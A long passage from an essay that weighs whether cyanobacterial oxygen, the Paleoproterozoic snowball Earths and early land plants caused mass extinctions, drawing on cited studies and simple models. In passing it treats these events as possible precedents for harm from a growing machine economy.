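In some places, microbes may have been exposed to high doses of oxygen long before it built up in the air. In Lake Fryxell in Antarctica, mats of cyanobacteria produce a layer of oxygenated water one or two millimetres thick, under ice and in water that otherwise has no oxygen. If early cyanobacteria did the same, the microbes living beside them would have had to tolerate the oxygen or move, while those a few centimetres away would have been unaffected.

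### Why nobody can count the lost species

Palaeontologists recognise a mass extinction by listing the species of shell, bone or leaf found below a layer of rock and counting how many also appear above it. Microbes from 2.4 billion years ago left few fossils, and many of those are simple spheres and threads. Bacteria of the same shape can live in very different ways, so we can rarely tell from a fossil whether the cell could withstand oxygen. Movements of the crust have also destroyed or altered much of the rock from that time.

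It is also unclear what counts as an extinction among bacteria, because they pick up genes from distant relatives, a process known as lateral gene transfer. *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations* mentions one group of oxygen-using enzymes whose history includes at least 68 such transfers. An oxygen-sensitive lineage could have survived by acquiring genes for oxygen defences from its neighbours. Its descendants would then differ from the original microbe, even though the lineage had not died out.

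For some purposes, biologists can use genomes instead of fossils, comparing the genes of living bacteria to reconstruct their family tree. But the tree includes only living bacteria and their ancestors, because a group that died out 2.4 billion years ago left no genome.

A made-up example shows how many extinctions can be missing from such a tree. Suppose there were 20 major groups of bacteria, each with 50 species, and oxygen killed nine species in ten at random. The chance that any one group lost all 50 is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so the chance that all 20 groups survived is about 90%. A biologist who looked at their descendants would probably find every major group, even though 90% of species had died out. Real poisoning would have hit groups confined to the sunlit surface hardest, rather than killing at random. Even so, we can't tell from the survival of the major anaerobic groups how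 many species died within them.

*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports that at a modern sulphur-rich site resembling parts of the ancient Earth, the microbes living without oxygen were far more diverse than those in the oxygen-exposed water nearby. The paper infers that the rise of oxygen cut back old ways of living and the lineages that depended on them. The difference in diversity is good evidence that oxygen can push anaerobes out of a habitat, but weaker evidence of extinction, because the old lineages are still alive a short distance away.

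### Had microbes met oxygen before?

A new gas should kill more widely if no microbes already tolerate it. Cyanobacteria must have faced oxygen first, since it formed inside their own cells. Fischer, Hemp and Valentine argue in *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* (2016) that early cyanobacteria reused systems that had evolved for other purposes and happened to protect against oxygen, and that more specialised defences came later.

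That helps explain why the cyanobacteria did not poison themselves. Other microbes could have had similar systems, or acquired them by gene transfer, but the argument does not show how many did. Fischer and his colleagues also assume that oxygen-producing photosynthesis began around 2.4 Ga, which would have given other microbes little time to adapt before oxygen levels rose.

*A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation* (Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to date these adaptations. It uses a molecular clock, which estimates how long ago two lineages split from the number of genetic differences between them. This method needs some known dates to work out how fast the differences accumulate, but there are few datable bacterial fossils. Davín and colleagues therefore worked out which ancestral bacteria could probably use oxygen and tied the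 emergence of that ability to the known date of the Great Oxidation Event.

The team combined two methods to trace when bacteria began using oxygen. Phylogenetic reconciliation compares the family trees of individual genes with the family tree of the bacteria to estimate which genes an ancestor carried, allowing for losses and transfers. The team then used machine learning to infer from an ancestor's likely genes whether it lived with or without oxygen. Among 1,007 species, ScienceAlert reports, they identified more than 80 changes from living without oxygen to using it. At least three came before the Great Oxidation Event, the earliest by about 900 million years, and one of these early changes was in an ancestor of the cyanobacteria.

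Davín and colleagues also infer that the ancestors of most major bacterial groups were anaerobes whose descendants began using oxygen only after the event. Those lineages survived the rise of oxygen, which is hard to reconcile with the death of nearly all life. Heavy losses within the groups remain possible, however, as the example above shows.

The researchers used the event to calibrate the clock, so their dates are not fully independent evidence that most changes followed it. Philip Hugenholtz, a member of the team, says in The Scientist's *Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth's Oxygen Boom* that he would like to see the work repeated on a larger data set. The University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it* reports that oxygen-using lineages then diversified faster than anaerobic ones. This does not show that anaerobes were dying, because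 one group can branch faster without the other shrinking.

In January 2026, Husain, Shang and colleagues published *Molecular clock evidence for an Archean diversification of heme-copper oxygen reductase enzymes*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that dates oxygen use by tracing one family of enzymes. These enzymes carry out the last step of respiration in most organisms that use oxygen. The researchers collected 35,984 sequences and removed near-duplicates and damaged entries, which left 5,360. A molecular clock calculation on that many would take too long, so they cut the set to 386 sequences that still covered the family's main branches.

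They tried two arrangements of the tree and fixed the ages of four branching points, with the root anywhere between 4.4 and 2.75 Ga. The results put the origin of the enzymes in the Mesoarchean, 3.2 to 2.8 Ga (MIT News, *Some early life forms may have breathed oxygen well before it filled*). Microbes living near cyanobacteria could then have consumed oxygen as it was released, hundreds of millions of years before it accumulated in the air. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) announced a separate estimate of 2.7 Ga for oxygen respiration in bacteria.

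Trost and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the enzymes arose only after oxygen entered the air. They object that molecular clocks usually assume genes pass from parent to offspring, whereas bacteria trade genes for oxygen use more often than most other genes, so a gene found throughout an ancient group may have arrived recently. They also say that Davín and colleagues took disputed chemical traces as proof of oxygen production by 3.2 Ga, which would make dates across the whole tree earlier.

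To avoid these problems, Trost and colleagues took a dated tree that other researchers had made for another purpose and marked which branches carry oxygen-using enzymes. The heme-copper enzymes that Husain and colleagues studied appeared in 33 separate clusters of branches, and another type appeared in 41, a scatter that gene transfer would produce. But Trost and colleagues also took the date of the Great Oxidation Event as the earliest possible origin of the enzymes, reasoning that an enzyme for using oxygen would have been useless without any. That assumption rules out finding an earlier date, so their alternative is weaker than their criticism of the clocks.

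The dates are still disputed, but they have limited bearing on whether there was a mass extinction. An enzyme that uses oxygen for energy is not necessarily a defence against it, and none of these studies dates the defences of the strict anaerobes that would have been the victims. If the early dates are right, some microbes had a long time to adapt before oxygen rose. If the late date is right, few were prepared, but the proposed 2% limit would have kept their exposure low, and gene transfer could have spread useful enzymes quickly.

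Microbes had time to adapt. In the 2006 ozone model, the atmosphere takes at least 50,000 years to change, which is 50,000 generations for a microbe that divides only once a year. Rocks from South Africa suggest that oxygen then came and went for about 200 million years.

### The die-off at the end of the event

There is some evidence of a huge microbial die-off late in this period, when oxygen fell rather than rose. Stanford's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* describes a 2019 study of Canadian rocks in which Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues concluded that the amount of life shrank drastically roughly 2 billion years ago, after a few hundred million years of plenty.

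The method relies on the oxygen in sulphate minerals. Ozone chemistry high in the atmosphere gives oxygen gas an unusual mixture of isotopes. Photosynthesis dilutes that mixture with ordinary oxygen taken from water. When sulphur on land reacts with the air, some atmospheric oxygen ends up in sulphate and later in rock. A strong ozone signal in the rock therefore suggests weak photosynthesis, although the amount of carbon dioxide in the air also affects the signal. Researchers have interpreted the Canadian signal as evidence that the biosphere shrank by more than 80%, probably because nutrients ran short.

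This is not evidence that oxygen poisoned life at 2.4 Ga. Oxygen was falling, so it did not cause the deaths, and a shortage of nutrients would have hurt the cyanobacteria that produced the oxygen. The measurement also reflects the total activity of living things, not the number of species. If every species lost 80% of its cells, the biosphere would shrink by 80% without any extinctions. Stanford compared the event to the end of the dinosaurs, when about three-quarters of plant and animal species disappeared, but that compares a loss of activity with a loss of species.

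The study shows that chemistry can reveal a die-off that left no fossils. But the same test would not work at the start of the Great Oxidation Event, because the signal forms in atmospheric oxygen and there was too little oxygen beforehand to provide a baseline.

Carbon isotopes give a rough idea of how life fared. Limestones from about 2.3 to 2.0 Ga contain unusually heavy carbon, a pattern known as the Lomagundi excursion. Geologists usually interpret this as a sign that microbes were producing enormous amounts of organic matter that was then buried in mud, which would mean that life as a whole was flourishing. But some think the signal comes only from shallow coastal waters. Even if life was flourishing overall, many species could have died out if cyanobacteria replaced them.

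### Where the anaerobes went

Anaerobes could find oxygen-free water not far below the surface. Oxygen enters the sea from the air and from photosynthesis near the surface, and microbes use it up as it moves down. *Bioavailability of Metal Ions and Evolutionary Adaptation* dates the oxygenation of the deep ocean to 0.6 to 0.8 billion years ago, about 1.8 billion years after oxygen rose in the air. The ocean today averages about 3,700 metres deep. If the early ocean was about as deep and oxygen reached only the top 100 metres, more than 97% of the water remained free of it.

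The oxygen-free refuges are smaller now but still extensive. Sea-floor mud and waterlogged soil often have no oxygen below the top few millimetres or centimetres, and the deep Black Sea has none. Animal guts are a much newer refuge. Cattle, termites and people all carry anaerobes, including methane-producing microbes, whose known species are all strict anaerobes.

The rise of oxygen even made possible new ways of living without it. Some bacteria get energy by combining ammonium with nitrite, and oxygen harms them. Yet *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations* reports that this way of life seems to have evolved only after oxygen built up in the air. Nitrite would have been scarce before then, because other microbes use oxygen to make it.

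Much of what happened to anaerobes is better described as displacement than extinction. A displaced population loses part of its range but survives elsewhere, often in smaller numbers. Displacement, like extinction, can involve enormous numbers of deaths, since microbes that cannot reach a refuge die. But a displaced lineage can spread again if conditions change, as anaerobes do whenever a lake or a patch of sea runs out of oxygen.

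The rise of oxygen was harder on anaerobes that needed light. Methane-producing microbes can live in dark mud, but the older photosynthetic bacteria could survive only where light reached oxygen-free water or mud, and oxygen appeared first in sunlit water. If any large group of microbes did vanish, it was most likely one that specialized in living at the sunlit surface. Relatives of these bacteria still live in sunlit places without oxygen, so their way of life survived even if many species died out.

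### The remaining tests

The second test is whether oxygen caused the deaths. Chemistry leaves little doubt that oxygen could kill microbes, and it almost certainly killed exposed cells near cyanobacteria. But those deaths left no record in the rocks, so nobody can separate them from losses with other causes. Some microbes may have lost the competition with cyanobacteria for phosphate and iron. Cold may have killed others, if the rise of oxygen brought on an ice age.

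The claim fails the third test, how much died, for lack of evidence. Nobody has a count of species from before or after the event, and the share lost could have been 5% or 75%. The claim that "almost all" died is much harder to defend, because a vast oxygen-free ocean remained and many anaerobic lineages survived.

The case does well on the fourth test because the damage was a side effect of how cyanobacteria fed. Splitting water releases oxygen whether or not anything nearby is sensitive to it, and cyanobacteria neither ate the anaerobes nor infected them. They did benefit from the damage in the model by Olejarz and colleagues, where the loss of iron to rust helps them displace their competitors.

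The evidence therefore supports the claim that the waste of one group of microbes made much of the Earth's surface hostile to others, killed very large numbers of cells and drove many lineages into places without oxygen. Some species probably died out too. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* goes further than the evidence allows by treating a loss that no one has measured as established.

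## Did the rise of oxygen freeze the Earth?

Oxygen may also have killed indirectly, by cooling the planet. Glaciers left deposits in several parts of the world between about 2.45 and 2.2 Ga, when oxygen rose, and at least once the ice seems to have reached the tropics. A common explanation is that oxygen destroyed the methane in the air, which had kept the planet warm. If so, the cold could have killed organisms far from any oxygen, as well as some that could tolerate it.

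### From methane to ice

The young Sun was about 19% fainter than today's, according to *Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents*. With Earth's current greenhouse gases and reflectivity, that would lower the average surface temperature from about 15 °C to about 0 °C. The paper therefore infers that the early air held more greenhouse gas, perhaps including 1,000 times as much methane as now.

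As oxygen rose, it turned methane into carbon dioxide, a weaker greenhouse gas. *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth* (Kopp, Kirschvink and colleagues, 2005) adds that less methane would have reached the air, because methane-making microbes would have retreated from the surface to the deep ocean and other microbes would have used oxygen to consume methane in the water.

*Dynamics of the Great Oxidation Event from a 3D photochemical-climate model* cites an estimate that a tenfold change in methane shifts the average surface temperature by about 4 °C. If this holds over the whole range, a fall in methane from 1,000 times today's level to today's level would cool the surface by about 12 °C.

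Ice would then have amplified the cooling, because it reflects more sunlight than open water does. Ingersoll describes this feedback with one equation for the surface temperature $T$:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \sigma\,(1-A)\,T_{eq}^4 - \sigma\,\epsilon\,T^4$$

Here $T_{eq}$ is the temperature of a perfectly black sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, $A$ is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, which rises as ice spreads, $C$ is its heat capacity and $\sigma$ is a physical constant. The term $\epsilon$ measures how freely heat escapes to space, so losing greenhouse gas raises it. When the temperature is steady,

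$$T = T_{eq}\left(\frac{1-A}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/4}$$

In Ingersoll's example, Earth absorbs 78% of incoming sunlight when warm but only 28% when frozen. With the same greenhouse gases, its average temperature would drop from 15 °C to about −50 °C. Under some conditions both states are stable, so a modest loss of greenhouse gas can tip a warm planet into the frozen state, and restoring the lost gas will not thaw it. Geologists call a planet covered almost entirely in ice a snowball Earth.

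Volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, and the weathering of rock removes it. Weathering slows in a cold climate, so carbon dioxide gradually builds up and counteracts the cooling. Kopp and colleagues estimate that this takes about a million years, so the methane had to disappear within about that time for ice to spread over the planet.

The best-supported steps are that oxygen destroys methane and that ice reflects sunlight. It is much less certain that the early air held so much methane, or lost it fast enough to freeze the Earth.

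### The case for a sudden freeze

Kopp and colleagues argued that the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis directly triggered a snowball Earth. Their evidence for the ice comes from South Africa's Makganyene rocks, which contain the kind of jumbled debris that glaciers leave. The debris is interleaved with lava that cooled about 11 degrees from the equator, a latitude recorded in the lava's magnetism. If there were glaciers that close to the equator, most of the planet was probably frozen.

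A bed of manganese ore about 50 metres thick lies just above the lava, and what remains of it covers 11 by 50 kilometres. Oxygen and nitrate are the only substances likely to be in seawater that can turn dissolved manganese into this kind of ore. Kopp and colleagues therefore infer that cyanobacteria released a great deal of oxygen soon after the thaw.

Kopp and colleagues also modelled how quickly cyanobacteria could have destroyed the methane. In the model, phosphorus and nitrogen limit the growth of cyanobacteria, and dissolved iron absorbs the oxygen they produce. Oxygen starts to escape from the sea once the ratio of phosphorus to iron entering it exceeds about 1 to 50. Today's ratio is about 1 to 2 if we count only iron from hot springs, but 1 to 64 if we also count iron from land. Kopp and colleagues thought that hot springs supplied most of the iron in the early ocean, in which case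 the ratio would have been well above the threshold.

They assumed that methane made up about a thousandth of the air. Destroying that much takes two thousandths of a bar of oxygen (a bar is roughly the pressure of today's atmosphere). If no new methane arrived, a surplus of a billionth of a bar of oxygen a year would destroy the methane in two million years. Their own estimate was between one million and a few million years, so the methane would have disappeared about as quickly as carbon dioxide recovered.

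Because the collapse would have been so fast, they concluded that cyanobacteria had evolved only shortly before it. As evidence, they cited Canada's three Huronian glaciations, which they placed before the South African one. Glaciers grind up rock, which releases phosphorus into the sea. If cyanobacteria had already existed, phosphorus released by the Huronian ice should have fed them and set off the rise of oxygen.

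### Which came first?

Later dating overturned that sequence but still puts oxygen before the snowball. *The Great Oxidation Event preceded a Paleoproterozoic "snowball Earth"* (Warke, Di Rocco and colleagues, 2020) reports sulphur isotope measurements from two drill cores from north-west Russia. The older core contains the sulphur anomaly that marks air almost free of oxygen. In the younger core, the anomaly is absent from the lower limestone, and glacial debris appears 60 metres higher up. Dates from igneous rocks place the anomaly's disappearance between about 2,501 and 2,434 Ma.

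The anomaly returns in the glacial debris, but only in layers full of material from eroded rock. Warke and colleagues therefore think it comes from old sulphur in that rock rather than from a drop in oxygen.

The South African lava is now dated to about 2,425 Ma, some 200 million years older than Kopp and colleagues believed. Its glaciation was therefore the first in the series, and most of the Huronian ice came later. Glaciations that followed the snowball can't show that cyanobacteria were absent before it, so this part of the argument for their late origin fails, though the methane mechanism doesn't depend on it.

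Warke and colleagues' dates allow the ice to have arrived anywhere from almost immediately to about 70 million years after oxygen began to build up in the air. A short gap would fit a collapse in methane. If the gap was tens of millions of years, carbon dioxide should have made up for the lost warmth before the ice arrived, unless plenty of methane survived the first rise of oxygen and disappeared later.

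*Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event* raises the possibility that the gap was even longer. Eroded rock can carry the sulphur anomaly into new sediment for 100 million years or more after oxygen rises, which would make the rise look later than it was. Warke and colleagues reply that eroded rock could have sustained the negative values in their older core for only 10,000 to 100,000 years. They call the collapse of methane their "preferred explanation" for the freeze, but their measurements don't test it directly.

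### Several glaciations

The record contains at least three glaciations, and perhaps four. Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans Induced by the Paleoproterozoic Snowball Earth Events*, compare them with the history of oxygen. Alcott and colleagues give a date for the last one and describe it as more regional than the others. Taken together with an older glaciation that Kopp and colleagues mention, the sequence looks like this:

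| Glaciation | Approximate date | Oxygen shortly before the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Pongola | 2.9 Ga | Very low |
| First (Makganyene) | 2.43 Ga | Above the sulphur threshold |
| Second (Bruce) | Between the first and third | Back below the threshold |
| Third (Gowganda) | 2.3 Ga | Probably below the threshold |
| Fourth | 2.25 Ga | Above the threshold, or still coming and going |

The methane explanation fits the first of the Huronian-age glaciations best. Oxygen had fallen back to very low levels before the second, so a new rise in oxygen is not an obvious cause of it. The Pongola glaciation reached middle latitudes almost 500 million years before the Great Oxidation Event, which suggests that large ice sheets could form on the early Earth without that event.

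Kopp and colleagues said that good evidence of Huronian ice at low latitudes would contradict their model, because cyanobacteria could evolve only once. Alcott and colleagues now describe the earlier glaciations as widespread and reaching low latitudes, and Harada and colleagues conclude that the third glaciation was probably a snowball. If they are right, something other than the evolution of cyanobacteria must have triggered at least one snowball.

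Ice may also have helped oxygen to rise. In the model by Harada and colleagues, a snowball ends only when carbon dioxide builds up to more than 0.2 atmospheres, about 500 times today's level. The hot climate after the thaw speeds up weathering, which washes phosphorus into the sea, where it feeds photosynthesis. The climate recovers in about 100,000 years, and oxygen spreads through the air and ocean over the next one to ten million. This matches a large shift in sulphur isotopes after the third glaciation. The researchers still call the causal links between oxygen and ice "obscure".

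*Dynamics of the Great Oxidation Event from a 3D photochemical-climate model* adds a chemical reason. Cold air holds less water vapour, so it produces fewer of the hydroxyl radicals that let methane and oxygen destroy each other. In the model, a global glaciation cuts oxygen loss to between a half and a tenth of its earlier rate. Cooling from any cause could therefore have helped oxygen past its threshold, although ice would also have reduced photosynthesis. Methane also builds up during a glaciation, and the warming it causes might have helped to end the glaciation and start the next cycle.

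### How much methane was there to lose?

Rocks provide very little direct evidence of ancient methane. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* says levels before the rise of oxygen could have been 100 to 10,000 times today's. By the rule of 4 °C for each tenfold change, a fall to today's level would cool the surface by 8 to 16 °C. Cooling of 8 °C would have frozen the planet only if it was already fairly close to freezing over.

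It is also unclear how much methane the rise of oxygen would have removed. In the ozone model by Goldblatt and colleagues, the amount of methane, $r/s$, depends on the supply of reactive material and the escape of hydrogen but not on oxygen. If a drop in that supply to a quarter sets off the rise of oxygen, methane also drops to a quarter, which would cool the surface by only about 2.4 °C.

That model leaves out a lot, and the real rise in oxygen may have destroyed more methane than it predicts. But even if the model is right about how oxygen rose, we can't assume that methane collapsed. The review *What the Solar System Can Teach Us About Rocky Exoplanets* also says only that a drop in methane "could have" brought on the cold.

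### Volcanoes, weathering and mountains

Other processes could have cooled the planet by removing carbon dioxide. Fresh lava weathers quickly, and *Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents* suggests that a continent breaking apart exposed a lot of it. The same paper finds that mountains strongly affected whether the planet froze over. It also notes that photosynthetic bacteria took up carbon dioxide, so they may have cooled the Earth independently of oxygen or methane.

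*Timing and tempo of the Great Oxidation Event* (2017) argues that enormous volcanic eruptions helped start and end global glaciations and influenced the rise of oxygen. If so, oxygen and ice might have appeared at around the same time partly because they shared a cause. Volcanism and the loss of methane could also have acted together, with one bringing the planet close to global glaciation and the other triggering it. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

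### Life under the ice

No one has counted the species that died in any of these glaciations. *Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth* (2000), an earlier paper from Kirschvink's group, says that global ice would have "drastically curtailed biological productivity". It infers this from the effect of ice on light and open water, and lower productivity doesn't necessarily mean extinctions. Kopp and colleagues raise the possibility that a new biological trait nearly ended life on Earth, but they don't estimate the losses.

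The freeze would have lasted until enough carbon dioxide built up to melt the ice, for which Kopp and colleagues cite a minimum of about 35 million years. The cold would have had little effect on microbes around hot springs on the sea floor. Microbes that needed sunlight were in much more danger, but cyanobacteria survived, so some places must have kept both light and liquid water. In one frozen state of the 3D climate model, sea ice stops 20 to 25 degrees from the equator and leaves a belt of open ocean. During the freeze, hot springs would have enriched the sea with nutrients that could feed a bloom of cyanobacteria after the thaw.

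### Harm at two removes

If the methane account is correct, cyanobacteria killed other organisms indirectly. The oxygen they released removed methane, and the resulting cold killed the organisms. Being able to tolerate oxygen would not have protected them. The case would widen the precedent for AI by showing that a growing population's waste can change the climate enough to kill even organisms it doesn't poison. Someone who checked only whether a machine economy's emissions were toxic to people could miss a danger of this kind.

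Unlike the machines in the AI argument, though, the growing population of cyanobacteria would have suffered too. Cyanobacteria need light and liquid water, so the ice would have harmed them as much as almost any other organism.

The first of the four tests, whether organisms caused the change, is harder to pass for the ice than for the oxygen. Life supplied the oxygen and probably most of the methane, but how much it contributed to the ice is unknown and may differ from one glaciation to the next. Any snowball Earth plausibly passes the second test, since severe cold would certainly have killed surface microbes, though no deaths are visible in the rocks. The third test, how much died, can't be settled without a count. The fourth is the easiest to pass, since cyanobacteria gained nothing from the cold and any deaths it caused were by-products of their growth.

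## Did the spread of land plants kill life in the sea?

The spread of plants over land may have helped cause two of the five largest mass extinctions. The first land plants were small and mosslike, and many marine species died out some time later, about 445 Ma, near the end of the Ordovician period. Forests came later, and another series of marine extinctions followed in the Late Devonian, between about 372 and 359 Ma. The case that plants contributed is stronger for the Devonian, although volcanoes and climate shifts may have mattered as much or more both times.

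Many of the organisms that died out had shells or skeletons, so palaeontologists can count them, which nobody can do for the microbes of 2.4 billion years ago. By the usual estimates, 49 to 60% of marine genera (groups of closely related species) and nearly 85% of marine species died out in the Late Ordovician. *Enhanced terrestrial nutrient release during the Devonian emergence and expansion of forests* (Smart, Filippelli and colleagues, 2022) cites a loss of about 40% of marine families and 60% of genera in the Late Devonian mass extinction.

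Estimates of the Devonian species lost vary more, from about 40% to the 75% that Frank and Sullivan give. The low figure is hard to reconcile with a loss of 60% of genera. A genus survives as long as any one of its species does, so the share of species lost is normally larger than the share of genera lost. Some of the confusion comes from treating separate crises as one. The Geological Society of America's *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants* counts at least six significant marine extinctions in the Devonian, and the two best known, at 372 and 359 Ma, are 13 million years apart.

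### How small plants could bring on ice

Rain takes up carbon dioxide from the air and becomes a weak acid, which slowly dissolves silicate rocks such as granite and basalt. Rivers carry the calcium to the sea, where it ends up in limestone along with the carbon. In simplified form, the whole process is

$$\mathrm{CaSiO_3 + CO_2 \rightarrow CaCO_3 + SiO_2}$$

Plants speed it up, because they and their fungi release acids onto the rock. Carbon dioxide then falls until weathering removes only as much as volcanoes add. A toy equation for that balance is

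$$V = f\,k\,C^{1/2}$$

Here $V$ is the volcanic supply of carbon dioxide, $C$ the amount in the air, $k$ a constant and $f$ the factor by which plants speed up total weathering on land. The square root, which sets how strongly weathering depends on carbon dioxide, is invented for this example. If plants cover 15% of the land and quadruple weathering there, $f$ is 1.45 and carbon dioxide falls to $1/1.45^2$, or about 48% of its earlier level.

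In 2012, a team led by Tim Lenton and Liam Dolan argued that the first plants did something like this. The team kept rocks in incubators for three months, some with a modern moss growing on them and some without (University of Exeter, *First plants caused ice ages*). The moss increased the release of calcium from beds of granite or andesite grains by 1.4 to 3.6 times and of magnesium by 1.5 to 5.4 times (Quirk, Leake and colleagues, 2015, *Constraining the role of early land plants in Palaeozoic weathering*). The estimated increase for phosphorus from granite was 58-fold.

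The team then used a model of the Earth system to estimate how such plants would have changed the Ordovician climate. *A Paleozoic oxygenation event driven by the first land plants* (Lenton, Mills and Daines, 2015) summarises their estimate that a plausible area of plant cover could have halved carbon dioxide and cooled the planet by about 5 °C. Phosphorus and iron washing into the sea would also have fed marine life, and its buried remains would have taken more carbon out of circulation. The University of Exeter puts this extra cooling at 2 to 3 °C and suggests that the nutrients could also have led to the marine extinction.

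The failure of other explanations gives some support to the role of plants. *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* (2025) points out that the ice arrived when the arrangement of the continents should have favoured a warm climate. It cites a climate model that failed to account for either this glaciation or the present run of ice ages, and it links each to a major change in vegetation. This is only weak evidence for plants, because anything else missing from the model could also explain the glaciations.

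### Were the plants big enough, and early enough?

Quirk and colleagues doubted that moss was a good stand-in for the first land plants. The oldest certain moss fossils date from only 330 Ma, and mosses lack the fungal partners that early plants had. The team instead used liverworts, flat, rootless plants closer to the earliest fossils. They grew them for a year at three levels of carbon dioxide, with mesh bags of basalt grains buried one or two centimetres deep.

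Per grain of rock, the liverworts raised calcium weathering by 2.5 to 7 times, at least as much as the moss did. Liverworts with fungal partners raised phosphorus release by 9 to 13 times, far below the 58 times reported for the moss. Quirk and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the moss's phosphorus content, which the 2012 team had assumed rather than measured. The assumed value was nearly five times what the liverworts contained.

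Quirk and colleagues' main objection is that liverworts and their fungi reach only about 10 centimetres down, while tree roots reach about 75, so a liverwort acts on far less rock. They estimate that, per square metre of land, the first plants sped up weathering by only 2.5 to 5% as much as modern trees do. The earlier work had assumed 25 to 75%. In the toy equation, cutting the plants' added effect to a tenth brings $f$ down to 1.045, and carbon dioxide then falls by about 8% instead of by half. They conclude that the effect would have been too small to start a glaciation, even with fresh rock from newly raised mountains.

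How widely these plants grew matters as much as how deep they reached. *High potential for weathering and climate effects of non-vascular vegetation* reports a simulation of where rootless plants and lichens could have lived in the Late Ordovician. The simulation gives a potential weathering rate of 2.8 cubic kilometres of rock a year, about three times today's global rate. But simulated weathering depends strongly on carbon dioxide, so it would have slowed as the plants used up the gas. This is like replacing the square root in the toy equation with a higher power, which makes the final drop in carbon dioxide smaller.

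Volcanic activity is another possible explanation. *Volcanism and basalt weathering drove Ordovician climatic cooling* (December 2025) dates the start of the cooling to about 475 Ma, roughly 5 million years before the oldest known remains of land plants. It attributes the cooling mainly to eruptions that covered land in fresh basalt, which weathers quickly, and says plants may have added to it later. The 5-million-year gap doesn't rule out plants as the initial cause, because they probably lived on land before the oldest remains found so far. *Biotic Control of Earth's Climate* cites estimates that plants had reached land by 480 or even 500 Ma.

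An earlier origin raises a different problem, though. Carbon dioxide should settle at a new level within about a million years of a change in weathering, but the ice reached its greatest extent about 445 Ma, at least 25 million years after the first plants. Plants could have triggered the ice only if they stayed scarce for most of that time and then spread quickly. There are too few fossils to show whether they did.

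It is also unclear how much carbon dioxide was in the air to begin with. Dahl, Harding and colleagues (2022), in *Low atmospheric CO2 levels before the rise of forested ecosystems*, review two kinds of evidence for the Late Ordovician. Chemical traces of plankton suggest 400 to 700 parts per million, while iron minerals in one fossil soil suggest about 17 times the pre-industrial level, or nearly 4,800. They add that in some climate models, ice sheets can persist at 12 to 14 times the pre-industrial level.

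Even if plants brought on the ice, the cold may not have caused all the deaths. The extinction came in two pulses. The first accompanied the growth of the ice, which cooled the oceans and drained shallow seas. The second came as the ice melted and water low in oxygen spread over the sea floor. Nutrients washed off the land could have helped remove that oxygen, but oxygen can also fall for other reasons. *Cooling-induced intensification of ocean anoxia in the mid-Paleozoic*, from March 2026, describes an episode in the following period, the Silurian, when low-oxygen water spread while the climate cooled and less of the nutrient phosphorus washed into the sea.

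### Roots, phosphorus and oxygen

The main hypothesis for how plants killed sea life in the Devonian is that they caused the sea to lose oxygen. Algae, like cyanobacteria, need phosphorus from weathered rock. Land plants need it too, and their roots release acids that free it from minerals. The plants take up some of this phosphorus, and rain washes some away. The loss is greatest when plants first colonise bare ground and falls as the soil matures, so a spreading forest should release a pulse of phosphorus into rivers.

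The extra phosphorus feeds algae, which die and sink, and bacteria use oxygen to break them down. Marine algae contain roughly 106 carbon atoms for each atom of phosphorus, and breaking them down uses one oxygen molecule per carbon atom. The phosphorus needed to use up the 250 micromoles of oxygen in a litre of today's surface seawater is therefore about

$$\frac{250}{106} \approx 2.4 \text{ micromoles per litre}$$

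That is less than a tenth of a milligram. Currents and contact with the air normally replace the oxygen, but only slowly in deep or poorly mixed water. Once the bottom water runs out of oxygen, the mud releases phosphorus it would otherwise hold, which feeds more algae.

Algeo, Berner and colleagues traced the Devonian crises to the evolution of plants with roots in *Late Devonian Oceanic Anoxic Events and Biotic Crises* (1995). Thomas Algeo and Stephen Scheckler expanded the idea in 1998. Until the Middle Devonian, most plants had shallow roots and grew beside water, so rock farther inland still held much of its phosphorus. Then *Archaeopteris*, a tree up to 30 metres tall with deep, spreading roots, moved into the continental interiors. Algeo and Scheckler proposed that soils thickened rapidly and nutrients poured into the shallow seas then covering parts of the continents, where blooms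 of algae used up the oxygen near the bottom. They also proposed that, over a longer time, weathering and the burial of carbon lowered carbon dioxide and led to a brief glaciation late in the period. They said that the links between land and sea still needed testing.

### What the lake sediments show

More than twenty years later, Smart and colleagues wrote that there was still no direct evidence that phosphorus drove the extinctions. Marine mud is a poor record of how much phosphorus came off the land, because low-oxygen water changes how much the mud keeps. The team instead compared phosphorus with metals such as titanium in lake and river sediments from three sites in northern Scotland and Orkney and two in East Greenland. Ordinary erosion delivers both, so a rise in phosphorus relative to titanium suggests that something was releasing extra phosphorus.

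Four of the five sites have clear pulses of phosphorus. The best match with an extinction is in river sediments at Heintzbjerg, Greenland, which span both stages of the crisis about 372 million years ago. During the second stage, phosphorus buildup there rose from 100–200 micromoles per square centimetre per thousand years to peaks of 4,000–8,000, at least a twentyfold increase. Lakes that formed after the last ice age, as plants took over newly exposed ground, have similar rates.

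The fifth site, Hoxa Head in Orkney, covers about 2.1 million years and has no sustained pulse. Smart and colleagues stress that it dates from well between two extinctions, which would make it a useful control. But Ella Ø in Greenland dates from between the same two extinctions and does have pulses. Unless Ella Ø is much closer in time to one of them, the phosphorus pulses match the extinctions only loosely.

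The largest phosphorus pulses occurred in the wettest parts of roughly 100,000-year climate cycles that followed changes in the Earth's orbit. More rain alone can't explain them, because phosphorus sometimes peaked when weathering was weak. Smart and colleagues suggest that wet periods let plants expand onto new ground, which released the phosphorus. If so, this would help explain why the crisis came at 372 Ma, at least 11 million years after trees evolved, which was by 383 Ma at the latest. Repeated bursts of expansion could account for several extinctions over that time.

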